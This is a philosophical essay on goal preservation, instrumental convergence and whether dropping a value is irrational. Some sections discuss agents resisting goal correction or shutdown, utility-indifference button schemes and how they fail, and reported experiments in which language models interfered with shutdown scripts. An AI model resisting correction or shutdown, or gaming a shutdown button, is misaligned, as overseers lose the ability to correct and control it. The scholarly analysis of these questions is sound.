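The argument also assumes that the agent judges the change by its present values. If Gandhi considered only how content he would be afterwards, the pill might look harmless, because he would be doing what he then wanted to do.

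Finally, the argument assumes that the agent's present values, taken together, don't favour the change. Ingrid's may favour it, because she also wants to sleep at night, and Odile's did once the patron had offered her 30 extra concerts. We find "Gandhi would refuse" convincing because we can't think of anything he cared about that the murders would have served.

Even when all these assumptions hold, the argument only predicts what an agent will choose. It doesn't show that choosing otherwise would break a rule of rationality, and *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that it wouldn't.

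### Utility indifference

Goal preservation is a problem for designers who might need to correct an agent's goals. Everitt and colleagues note that if the original utility function was badly specified, a realistic agent will resist having it replaced, because the replacement would do worse by the original function. Similarly, suppose an agent's utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want. If the agent scores the future by the function it has today, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

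One response is to leave the agent's utility function unchanged. Hibbard describes a proposal by Daniel Dewey in which an agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each a probability based on the behaviour it observes. If the rule for assigning these probabilities stays fixed, new evidence can change the agent's aims without replacing the standard it judges by, so the agent has no obvious reason to stop learning.

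Another response, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, is utility indifference, which tries to remove the agent's incentive to resist. Suppose that the designers have a button that turns the chess program into a draughts program. They give it a combined utility function. If nobody presses the button, its utility is its chess score. If someone does, its utility is its draughts score plus a constant that makes up the difference. Let C be the chess score it expects if nobody presses the button, and D the draughts score it expects if someone does. The constant is C − D, so if C is 6 and D is 4, the program gets a bonus of 2. If the probability of a press is p, its expected utility is

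p × (D + (C − D)) + (1 − p) × C = C

The expected payoff no longer depends on the probability p, so the program gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. After a press, the bonus is the same whatever the program does, so it tries to play draughts well.

The equation also shows the scheme's defects. D has dropped out as well, so before the button is pressed the program cares only about C. It won't prepare for draughts, and would give up every draughts set it owned for a tiny improvement in its chess. It has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any program it writes as a successor. If maintaining the button would lower its chess score even slightly, it will let the button break.

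C also covers only the futures in which nobody presses the button. The program could raise C by arranging for someone to press the button whenever it was about to lose, because the remaining futures would then be mostly wins. Defining C differently might remove this incentive, but a program that is exactly indifferent to the button would still have no reason to keep the button working.

Utility indifference nevertheless shows that maximising expected utility doesn't by itself make an agent protect its values. The program maximises expected utility, foresees the effect of the button and judges that effect by its present utility function. It still doesn't protect its interest in chess, because the designers chose a function that compensates it for losing that interest.

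A more recent proposal is to make agents indifferent to how long they run. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in small grid worlds to collect coins without favouring longer or shorter runs. In one of Thorstad's examples, there are two coins and a run lasts two steps, but the agent can extend it to five by pressing a button. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button so that it can collect both coins. An agent trained to be neutral chooses at random between a short run and a long one, and collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. Thorstad objects that this makes the agent worse at its job, and that the loss grows without limit as we add coins it can reach only in a long run. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this drawback.

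### How much follows for real systems

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He treats her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. In one of his examples, Sia must first decide whether to keep her desires. If she keeps them, she will then choose between a and b. If she changes them, her new desires will lead her to choose a.

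Suppose an agent cares only about whether she gets a or b. If she prefers a, changing her desires makes no difference. If she prefers b, she has a reason to keep her desires, so she will. She has no reason to change them in either case.

Gallow then lets Sia care about whether her desires change. She can now bring about three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. She will keep her desires if her favourite outcome is one of the first two, and Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to do so. If how much she likes each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be her favourite, so the probability is 2/3. It would be 9/10 if she had nine options after keeping her desires and still only one after changing them.

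This supports goal preservation, which Gallow calls the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But in the simple case, one in three randomly chosen Sias would still change her desires, because she would like that outcome best. Gallow also stresses that his result concerns particular decisions, and he doesn't say how often agents will face them. In another of his cases, involving two buttons, changing her goals is the best way for Sia to achieve them. An agent can also be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do either. For example, people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

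Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful for an agent to have and what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Likewise, a system might achieve its present goals better if nobody ever altered them, but it won't necessarily spend much effort guarding them. That depends on how much effort it would take and what else the system could do.

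It is reasonable to assume that an agent's desires are random if we know nothing about how it was made, but developers train real systems for particular tasks. Gallow grants the assumption for the sake of argument, although he thinks it is fair to question. Thorstad criticises a similar assumption in a paper by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who suppose that we can learn nothing from an agent's training about what it will value in situations the training didn't include. He replies that a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never come across an albino snake.

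Thorstad also objects that arguments for instrumental convergence usually consider one goal at a time, but an agent, human or machine, may have many. Survival might help with one of its goals but not with all of them together, because it might also value human wellbeing or respect for human preferences. He is discussing whether systems would resist shutdown, but the same point applies to values. A system that wants to make paperclips and also wants to do what its owners ask might let them remove its interest in paperclips. Ingrid's concern for the river gives her some reason to keep that concern, but we don't yet know whether her other values give her a stronger reason to let it go.

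Thorstad raises a related difficulty for a theorem that Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley showed that, under certain assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk than drop it, but drops it when he asks. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also do as they ask. A request might also change the agent's beliefs. If it wants people to flourish and they urgently ask to correct its goals, their request is evidence that its present goals are leading it to do harm.

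But this depends on what the agent values. An agent that cared only about paperclips would learn from the same request that people disliked paperclips, but this would give it no reason to cooperate. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects advanced systems to be so indifferent to human wishes has to defend that expectation.

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines accounts of what it means for an action to promote a goal, based on probability and on fit, and argues that neither kind supports the alarming conclusions people have drawn from Bostrom's thesis. One difficulty arises if promoting a goal means making its achievement more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. If the agent would keep its goal by doing nothing, then keeping the goal doesn't promote it. We could say instead that dropping the goal would make its achievement less likely, but that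 uses a different standard of comparison.

Language models provide some evidence, but most of it concerns shutdown. Thorstad reviews experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which some models interfered with a shutdown script so they could finish a task. Clearer instructions greatly reduced this behaviour, and in one follow-up eliminated it. The models may simply have been trying to do the work they were given. Also, a system that accepts being switched off might still resist changes to its values.

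## Whether abandoning a value breaks a rule of rationality

Odile refused the drug because taking it would have meant eight fewer concerts for the town. If she had taken it anyway, with no patron and nothing to gain, we would think she had acted strangely, but it isn't obvious which rule of rationality she would have broken. The most likely candidate is the rule that an agent should take suitable means to its ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that abandoning a goal doesn't break this rule.

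### The timing problem

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An agent violates means-rationality only if it fails to take a required means to a goal that it has at the time.
2. While the agent still has a goal, deciding to abandon it is not a failure of this kind.
3. Once the agent has abandoned the goal, it no longer has it, so leaving it unachieved is not a failure of this kind either.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning a goal violates means-rationality.

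One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She doesn't act against her goal on either day, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

Southan said in an online debate that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it, and that an agent can rationally keep a goal for this reason. He denies only that means-rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. The argument also sets ends-rationality aside, because the claim that capable agents will protect their goals is supposed to cover even agents that never assess their ends. An agent that chose its ends for reasons could obviously find a reason to change them.

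The rule about suitable means doesn't settle whether Ronya went wrong, because it doesn't specify whether a means can be suitable if its only use is to keep her pursuing the end. So the dispute is mostly about step 2.

### Marian's decision

A critic in the online debate attacked step 2 with a simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. Unless she presses a certain button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish the wall. She knows this and doesn't press the button. The critic argues:

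- On the first day, Marian has the goal of painting the wall.
- She knows that she will finish it only if she still has the goal on the second day, so keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it.
- It is means-irrational to have a goal and not take a means that one knows to be necessary.
- So Marian is irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press the button.

Southan, Ward and Semler call this kind of challenge the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. If Marian poured her paint down the drain on the first day, she would still want to paint the wall on the second but be unable to. But they make an exception when the means the agent gives up is the goal itself. Such an agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it, so they think it may rationally set itself up to fail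 in this way.

The critic answered that failing to achieve a goal is not what makes someone irrational about means, which seems right. Marian might fail despite taking every sensible step, because it rains for a week. She might also succeed without taking any, because a neighbour paints the wall for her. We judge her rationality by what she does about the goal while she has it.

The exception is also hard to limit. Suppose Ingrid, in her campaigning days, wants the river to run free after her death and knows it will only if she leaves money to a trust. She never makes a will. When the dam goes up she is dead and has no goals, so she never fails to achieve a goal she has at the time. But she neglected a means to something she wanted, and we would criticise her for it. A defender could say that the exception covers only goals an agent gives up on purpose, but would need a different reason for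 the exception, because the current one applies equally well to Ingrid's failure to make a will.

Or suppose Marian pours away her paint on the first morning and lets the goal lapse that night. By the second day she no longer wants to paint the wall, so having no paint doesn't frustrate any goal she has then. If that excuses letting the goal lapse, it seems to excuse pouring away the paint too, even though she still wanted a blue wall when she poured it away.

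Another critic counted the failures Ronya would foresee on Monday. She will never decline cake if she keeps her goal, but will decline it once if she abandons the goal. So if she wants to decline cake as rarely as possible, she should keep the goal. Southan replied that both counts are zero, because the goal she fails by declining the cake on Tuesday is one she no longer has.

The same critic suspected that the argument works only for very short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that each produce 10 paperclips, but the second also replaces its interest in paperclips with an interest in cakes. If the agent cares only about the paperclips it produces in the next step, the actions are equally good and it may choose the second. If it cares about its lifetime total, and would produce another 90 by keeping its goal, the first action yields 100 paperclips and the second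 yields 10. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant because he is not predicting what an agent will do. But if means-rationality tells the agent to choose by its present goal, the difference in lifetime totals also affects what it *should* do.

The critics' argument applies only when keeping the goal is a necessary means to achieving it. Rippon, in *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle*, notes that an agent need not take one sufficient means if it takes another that is equally good. If Marian pays a decorator on the first day, she can let her goal lapse and the wall will still be painted blue. Sometimes keeping a value is also a poor way to promote what one values. Odile served her concerts better by giving up her interest in them, and the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh has argued that an agent's preferences can give it reason to replace them.

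### Goals that an agent doesn't mind losing

Southan has said that timing turned out not to be the real issue, and that he kept the name after revising the argument for publication. He directed people who pressed the point about Marian to the paper's replies to the delay objection and the "goal-first objection". The deeper question is whether an agent wants the goal to be achieved or only wants not to fail at a goal it still has.

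One participant in the debate thought Southan was describing goals without desires, and doubted that these would be goals at all. If you tell your boss that you have a goal of finishing a report but have no desire to finish it, your boss might reasonably think you are lying. If you do want to finish it, you have some motive to avoid anything that would stop you, including a change in what you want.

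Southan defines a goal as an end the agent intends to bring about, and a terminal goal as one it pursues for its own sake. On this definition, an agent could pursue an end without caring whether it will continue to do so. He thinks we shouldn't assume that a superintelligent machine would care about things the way people do.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if they still want to swim then. If they lose interest before moonrise, not swimming doesn't frustrate their earlier desire. Other desires have no such condition. Gandhi, for example, wants to avoid murder even if he later stops being against it.

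If Ronya's desire for cake is like the desire to swim, she doesn't frustrate it by abandoning it, and Southan, Ward and Semler are right about her, though Southan thinks cake isn't the best example. But if Marian wants the wall to be blue whether or not she goes on wanting it, losing the goal frustrates her present desire, and the critic is right. The paper's conclusion then holds for goals that a person wants achieved only if she still wants them, but it isn't a general truth about means and ends.

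Southan resists the idea that we should protect even the second kind of goal. He imagines Ally, an altruist who wants to treat everyone's interests like her own, and Egon, who wants only to satisfy his own. Southan doubts that he would accept an explanation of why both should protect their goals. An agent can have reasons to keep a goal that have nothing to do with means. Gandhi, for example, may believe that murder is wrong, which would give him a moral reason to refuse the pill. Southan also imagines the last human on earth giving up the goal of having consistent values. If consistency was good for her, she has made a mistake about her own welfare. But an agent with no welfare could not make that mistake, and the claim about goal preservation was supposed to cover that agent too.

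Marian wants the wall to be blue. If means-rationality includes choosing by one's present goals, that desire is enough to explain why she should press the button, without appealing to morality or welfare. To reject this explanation, Southan has to deny that means-rationality includes choosing by present goals. He can say that this is an extra assumption about how an agent scores the future, and designers could build an agent that scores it differently, such as the hedonistic chess program.

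One critic proposed separating what an agent aims at, such as paperclips, from the rule it uses to score the future. He expected developers to build systems that score the future by their present values, because people roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for building useful systems that don't. Southan found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a prediction about what people will probably build, whereas the original claim was supposed to follow from instrumental rationality alone and hold even for a machine unlike anything we know. Thorstad lists the paper among recent challenges to the argument from instrumental convergence.

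### Wide and narrow scope

Philosophers disagree about how to formulate the means-end rule, and the formulation affects whether someone can legitimately satisfy the rule by dropping an end. Suppose someone intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes she can do so only if she registers online.

- **Narrow scope:** If she intends to swim and believes this, then rationality requires her to intend to register.
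- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if she intends to swim and believes this, she intends to register.

In the narrow-scope version, if she intends to swim, she is required to intend to register. Giving up the race doesn't meet that requirement, although it does stop the requirement from applying. In the wide-scope version, she can satisfy the requirement equally well by intending to register or by giving up the race, just as Ingrid could give up her goal instead of intending to sue.

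The narrow-scope version resembles ordinary advice. If someone wants to swim, we tell her to register, and we don't usually add that she could stay at home instead. But the narrow-scope version faces the bootstrapping objection. If intending an end gives someone a reason to take the means, people can create reasons just by forming intentions. A man who decides to poison his aunt would then have a reason to buy poison, however bad his decision was.

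*Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a similar example. Someone intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. The wide-scope rule doesn't imply that he ought to intend the murder, because he could comply by revising his ambition or his belief instead. But if he can't change either, he can comply only by intending the murder. If we ought to take the only available way of doing what we ought to do, the wide-scope rule then seems to imply that he ought to intend the murder after all. The rule is therefore much more attractive for agents that can give up their ends.

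Another response is to derive the reason for the means from whatever reasons support the end. The poisoner then has no reason to buy poison, since he has no good reason to kill his aunt. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) objects that this fails when an agent has several permissible options. If the swimmer could just as well have gone hiking that day, there may be as much reason to buy hiking boots as to register for the race, but once she has chosen the race she surely needs the registration and not the boots. The paper proposes that instrumental reasons are reasons to do something *for the sake of* an end, not just to do it.

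On the narrow-scope version of the rule, if Marian intends to paint the wall and believes she will do so only if she intends to keep the goal, rationality requires her to intend to keep it. She breaks this requirement on the first day, as the critic said. By the second day she has lost the goal, so the requirement no longer applies, but this doesn't undo the earlier violation.

On the wide-scope version, Marian could comply with the rule by dropping the goal immediately, even though dropping it seemed to break the rule. But she doesn't lose the goal until overnight. Between deciding not to press the button and then, she intends to paint the wall, believes she must keep the goal to do it, and doesn't intend to keep it. The wide-scope rule forbids this combination too, so the critic doesn't need the narrow-scope version to find fault with her.

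Ingrid plans to take two years to give up her concern for the river. This breaks neither version of the rule, because the rule governs intentions, and she gave up her intention to protect the river when she left the committee. People often care about things they don't intend to do anything about, such as the fate of a former employer. Ingrid would break the rule only if she still intended to stop the dam while making sure that she would lose interest before the inquiry.

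### The Russian nobleman

The timing problem rests on the assumption that an irrational agent must be irrational at some particular time. Sergio Tenenbaum rejects this assumption in *Rational Powers in Action* (2020). As Andreou (2023) reports, he holds that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. Suppose Ingrid has a year to write her evidence for an inquiry. She can reasonably go for a walk on any given afternoon, since one afternoon makes no difference. But if she walks every afternoon, she will have written nothing by the end of the year, and it may be impossible to say which walk was the mistake.

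If Tenenbaum is right, an agent can be irrational without being irrational at any particular moment. But it doesn't follow that people who abandon their goals are irrational. Throughout the year, Ingrid wanted to finish her evidence, so we judge the year by that aim. If someone drops an aim halfway through, we would need another rule to determine whether it still applies to the later months.

Parfit gives the best-known example of conflict between a person's earlier and later aims. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to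 him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

When he is middle-aged, he does ask her to revoke the document. Parfit is interested in what she should do. Normally a person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, but she might think that the middle-aged man can't release her from a promise she made to the young one.

The young man uses the document to protect the peasants' land even if his ideals fade. The document does nothing to preserve the ideals themselves, so the case doesn't support a rule that an agent must keep its values, even if it supports a rule that an agent should act on its present ones. The middle-aged man also takes suitable means to his ends when he asks his wife to revoke the document. He is irrational only if he should have kept his old ideals or should still give them some weight, and the means-end rule requires neither.

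### The time-slice view

Brian Hedden argues in *Reasons without Persons* (2015) that no rule of rationality links a person's attitudes at different times. On his time-slice view, what rationality requires of you now depends only on your current mental states. Your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. Learning that you used to be sure of something may give you evidence for it, just as learning that a sensible friend was sure of it would.

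Hedden denies that rationality requires people to keep their earlier plans, partly because of a problem about personal identity. Suppose a machine scans a woman, destroys her body and builds two exact copies of her in different cities. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her. If there were such a requirement, we would have to settle this disagreement before we could say whether the copies must keep her plans. Hedden thinks we can judge whether each copy is rational by looking at what it now believes and wants.

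An obvious objection is that an agent whose values change can predictably do badly by its own standards. Hedden calls such cases diachronic tragedies. The agent performs one sequence of actions, although at every stage it would prefer to have performed another that was available to it. Parfit's nobleman can serve as an example, with invented numbers. He will have some money to give away at 25 and the same amount at 60, and each time he can give it to a political party or a hospital. At 25 he favours the radicals, and he knows that at 60 he will favour the conservatives.

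- A gift to the radicals is worth 10 by his values at 25 and −10 by his values at 60.
- A gift to the conservatives is worth −10 by his values at 25 and 10 by his values at 60.
- A gift to the hospital is worth 4 by both.

| Gift at 25 | Gift at 60 | Total by his values at 25 | Total by his values at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radicals | Conservatives | 0 | 0 |
| Radicals | Hospital | 14 | −6 |
| Hospital | Conservatives | −6 | 14 |
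| Hospital | Hospital | 8 | 8 |

At 25 he expects to support the conservatives later whatever he does now. His total will therefore be 0 if he supports the radicals and −6 if he supports the hospital, so he supports the radicals. At 60 that gift is in the past, and his total will be 0 if he supports the conservatives and −6 if he supports the hospital, so he supports the conservatives. The two gifts cancel out, while two gifts to the hospital would have been worth 8 by his values at either age.

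A rule that rational agents never change their values would avoid this result, but Hedden points out that groups of people can produce it too. If a young radical and her conservative neighbour each had one gift to make, they could end up with the same numbers, and we wouldn't call either of them irrational for disagreeing with the other. Hedden also thinks the better sequence was never an option for the young man, who at 25 can choose his first gift but not what he will do at 60. If a lawyer could bind him to give to the hospital both times, signing the contract would be an option, and he should take it.

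Someone who thinks that a person's life has a special unity will reject the comparison with neighbours. The nobleman is using his money to work against himself, which seems more foolish than working against someone else. But we can explain much of this apparent foolishness without a rule linking different times. Most people at 25 want their lives to go well as a whole, and that gives them a present reason to avoid wasting both gifts.

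The time-slice view only partly helps Southan, Ward and Semler. If it is correct, no separate rule requires Marian to keep on Tuesday the goals she had on Monday. But it still allows us to judge her decision on Monday by the goal she has that day, which is all the critic asked for.

### Desire Reflection

In *No Regrets* (2008), Frank Arntzenius defends a rule he calls Desire Reflection. Roughly, a rational agent should not be able to foresee that its desires will change.

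The rule has to be stated carefully, because new information changes what we want all the time. Suppose the chooser from the earlier example, who gives the boat a 50% chance of being seaworthy, will have a surveyor's report on it tomorrow. The boat's expected utility will then be either 200 or 20, and she can't tell which. These average 110, its expected utility today, so she can't foresee a change in any particular direction.

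Arntzenius uses the rule to criticise evidential decision theory, which tells agents to choose the act that would be the best news about what will happen. Suppose that the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. Mary can make one of two bets:

- On the Yankees, she wins $1 or loses $2, so she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70.
- On the Red Sox, she wins $2 or loses $1, so she expects 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −$0.70.

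She should bet on the Yankees. But before she bets, a perfect predictor will tell her whether she is going to win. Under evidential decision theory, she should then choose the Red Sox either way. If she hears that she will win, the Red Sox bet pays $2 instead of $1, and if she hears that she will lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. So before she hears anything, she can foresee that she will want to make the worse bet.

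Mary wants money throughout, and only her desire to make a particular bet changes. The example therefore doesn't support a rule against changing what Arntzenius calls basic desires, which are desires about how things go in full detail. Suppose the woman considering the boat also foresees that she will enjoy sailing less by tomorrow, so that a year on a sound boat will be worth only 150 to her. The average of her future figures is then 85, below today's 110. Her change of desire is foreseeable, but it is hard to see why expecting one's tastes to change would be irrational.

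The rule may seem plausible because it resembles a principle about belief that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, which says that your present confidence in something should match the confidence you expect to have later. This is sensible when you will have more evidence later, but not, as David Christensen pointed out in 1991, when you expect to take a drug that will convince you that you can fly. Basic desires usually don't change because someone has gathered more evidence about what to want, so there is less reason to treat the later desires as a guide.

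Extending Desire Reflection to basic desires would also have strange results for the nobleman. He would be irrational at 25 simply because he expects his ideals to fade, even if he is doing everything he can to keep them. He could comply by finding a way to make them last, or by becoming a conservative immediately. Similarly, Ingrid could comply by giving up her concern for the river now instead of in two years. Since this would satisfy the rule as well as keeping the value would, the rule can't explain why she ought to keep it.

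### Weighing past, present and future values

Richard Pettigrew suggests in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that an agent should take its values at different times into account when it chooses. He treats a person as something like a group of selves, each with its own utilities, and recommends choosing by a weighted average of them. In a simple case with one past, one present and one future self, the value of an outcome is

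U = a × U(past) + b × U(present) + c × U(future)

The weights a, b and c add up to 1. If b is 1, the agent considers only its present values.

We can try this on the simplified version of Ingrid's choice between the river and quiet, where each good year counts for one point. All three selves score staying at 8. Her past and present selves score moving at 5, and her future self, who cares only about quiet, scores it at 10. Moving is then worth 5 × (a + b) + 10 × c, which equals 5 + 5c. This is more than 8 only if c is above 0.6, so she should move only if her future self has more than 60% of the weight.

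Suppose each year of her adult life counts equally, and she has forty years of caring behind her and ten ahead. Then c is 0.2, moving is worth 6, and she should stay. If we leave out her past and split the weight equally between present and future, moving is worth 7.5, and she should still stay, but only narrowly.

It isn't obvious that past values should count at all. Parfit wanted to be a poet when he was young, but thought this gave him no reason to write poetry once he had lost the desire. Pettigrew suggests that we may owe something to earlier selves who made sacrifices for us. This has some appeal in Ingrid's case, since at thirty she gave up her weekends for a campaign she expected her older self to finish. But the younger Ingrid might have been appalled to learn that her sacrifice would oblige her to keep campaigning when she was sixty and tired.

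The calculation, like scoring by later values, requires a common scale for the utilities of different selves. If a quiet year counted for half as much, no choice of weights would make moving the better option. Pettigrew recognises that his proposal depends on comparing utilities between selves and discusses how we might do so.

Another difficulty is that moving would create the self that approves of moving. As c approaches 1, Ingrid's choice becomes more like the hedonistic chess program's, and she should become whoever is easiest to satisfy. Giving weight to her past and present values limits this tendency but doesn't remove it. If the move could make her ecstatic about something trivial, with a utility of 100 on the common scale, it would be worth 5 + 95c, and a weight of just over 3% on her future self would justify it.

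## Values that recommend their own replacement

Odile gave up her love of concerts so that there would be more concerts. This was worthwhile only because of an eccentric patron, but people also have self-effacing values in more ordinary circumstances.

Parfit (1984) describes a writer called Kate whose strongest wish is to write the best books she can. She finds the work rewarding because the books matter so much to her, but she works so hard that she sometimes collapses with exhaustion and becomes depressed. She would be happier if she worked a little less, but she would reliably do that only if she cared much less about her books, and then the work would bore her. So if Kate wanted happiness above all, she would have a reason to make writing the best books she can her strongest wish instead.

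In Parfit's other example, a driver's car breaks down in a desert at midnight. The only other person on the road is a stranger, and the driver offers him a large reward, payable on arrival, for a lift home. But the driver can't lie convincingly, and he never does anything that he believes will be worse for him. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, so he wouldn't pay. The stranger can tell, and leaves him in the desert. The driver can't solve the problem by deciding to pay, because according to Parfit nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. To get the lift, he would have to become a person who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for him.

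Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. The theory that everyone should aim at their own good is indirectly self-defeating for Kate and the driver. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, since it implies that the driver should become trustworthy if he can. Similarly, if a doctor tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and the patient stays put and dies, the doctor's advice wasn't at fault.

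### The armed robbery

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) takes a more extreme case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and orders him to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are at least fifteen minutes away, and the robber threatens to start killing the man's children. Opening the safe might not save them, because the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. So the man takes a drug that makes him briefly very irrational. He beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber sees that threats are useless and that the man won't call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone.

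It was rational to take the drug, but Parfit thinks what the man does under its influence is irrational. The man has caused himself to act against his values for a while, but he hasn't abandoned any of them, since he still loves his children and wants to keep his manuscripts. If the drug had instead made him indifferent to his children, the threat would have been just as useless, and he would have abandoned his love for them to save them.

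The philosopher David Gauthier argued instead that burning the manuscripts is rational, because an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in the agent's interest to have. He added that the crazy acts are useful anyway, because they convince the robber. Parfit replied with a case in which the robber sees the man swallow the drug and knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts then achieves nothing, but Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational.

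Parfit also imagines two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The second person makes himself disposed to ignore all threats. This works until the first, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that refusing would be rational. He later restricted his view to dispositions that the agent still has reason to think made his life go better. But Parfit points out that the disposition might have saved the man's life the previous year, in which case the restricted view still implies that he should refuse, even though he would die.

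### A Prisoner's Dilemma with visible preferences

Gauthier was mainly interested in promises and agreements. He wanted to show that keeping them is rational even when breaking them would pay, and he used a Prisoner's Dilemma to do it. Suppose that Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and that each cares only about their own points. Ann's points are:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
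|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Ann defects | 3 | 1 |

Bob's points follow the same pattern as the payoffs for Sen's two prisoners. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

Now suppose that each person can see the other's preferences and dispositions before choosing, but not the other's choice. They can also change their own characters beforehand. Gauthier recommends a disposition to cooperate with people who have the same disposition and to defect against others. Two people who have it and act on it get 2 points each. Since people benefit from having this disposition, he concludes that it is rational for them to act on it, although either could get 3 by defecting.

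In *Preference's Progress*, MacIntosh (1991) argues that this disposition is unstable if Ann's preferences stay the same. Before Bob chooses, it might gain her a point by leading him to cooperate, but after he has chosen, it can only lose her one. She still wants as many points as possible, so she now has the same reason to drop the disposition that she had to adopt it. Bob can foresee this, and Ann can foresee that he would do the same. Neither has any reason to trust the other, so they end up with 1 point each.

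Gauthier could reply that a rational agent would adopt whichever disposition is best overall, and that a disposition Ann is going to drop won't earn Bob's cooperation. MacIntosh answers that once Bob has made his choice, a different disposition is best for Ann from then on. Ann could get round this by making her disposition irrevocable. She and Bob would then get 2 points each, but her disposition would force her to do something she had every reason not to do. As in the robbery, acquiring the disposition would have been rational, but this wouldn't make it rational to act on it.

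MacIntosh's solution is for Ann to change what she wants. If she comes to prefer cooperating with Bob to gaining an extra point, she no longer has a reason to defect after he has chosen. Cooperating is now what she most wants to do, so she can do it without resisting temptation.

It isn't enough for her to rank joint cooperation first. Suppose that she and Bob both do this, and that each now gives 3 to joint cooperation, 2 to defecting against a cooperator, 1 to joint defection and 0 to cooperating with a defector. If Ann thinks Bob will cooperate with probability p, then:

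- Cooperating is worth 3p.
- Defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p.

She should therefore cooperate only if p is above 1/2. But Bob's choice depends in the same way on what he expects her to do, so neither of them can work out from their preferences what the other will do.

MacIntosh therefore proposes more complicated preferences. Roughly, Ann should prefer to defect against anyone who always cooperates, always defects or is likely to defect this time, and to cooperate with anyone else who has preferences like these. She can see Bob's preferences, so she no longer has to guess what he will do before she has a reason to cooperate. If Bob has made the same change, they both cooperate and each gets 2 points on the original scale.

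Here is how the change affects Ann's points on that scale:

| Ann's partner | Ann keeps her old preferences | Ann adopts the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wants only points | 1 | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| Has the new preferences | 1 | 2 |

The new preferences never lose Ann points and sometimes gain her one, so her desire for points gives her a reason to replace that desire. In the second row, though, she still exploits anyone who is unconditionally kind. This is awkward for MacIntosh, because he presents the theory as showing that it can be rational to become moral.

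### When values require, forbid or permit a change

MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, generalises this into a theory of when a rational agent changes its values. An agent with no values may adopt any. Once it has a coherent set, the theory judges a change by whether it makes the things the agent values more likely:

- If keeping its values would serve them best, the agent must keep them.
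- If replacing them would serve them best, it must replace them.
- If it makes no difference, it may do either.

Most values fall under the first rule, in line with goal preservation. Ann's desire for points falls under the second. To illustrate the third, MacIntosh imagines someone who likes to collect peaches. Peaches become extinct and his collection rots. Wanting peaches can no longer get him any, so he is free to want something else, such as to be a philosopher.

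The theory's implications for Ingrid depend on the facts. If she cared only about the river and her campaigning still helped it, she would have to go on caring. If the dam were certain to go ahead, she could stop. If her values as a whole favoured sleep and time with her grandchildren over anything she could still do for the river, and her concern was keeping her from both, she would have to stop. This last result is rather strict. She couldn't stay loyal to the river just because she always had been, unless she valued loyalty.

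MacIntosh also claims that a value can justify something only while the agent holds it. On this view, Ann's desire for points justified her in acquiring the new preferences, but it can't justify her in having them once the desire is gone. MacIntosh answers that the new preferences then justify themselves, because having them makes her more likely to do what they favour.

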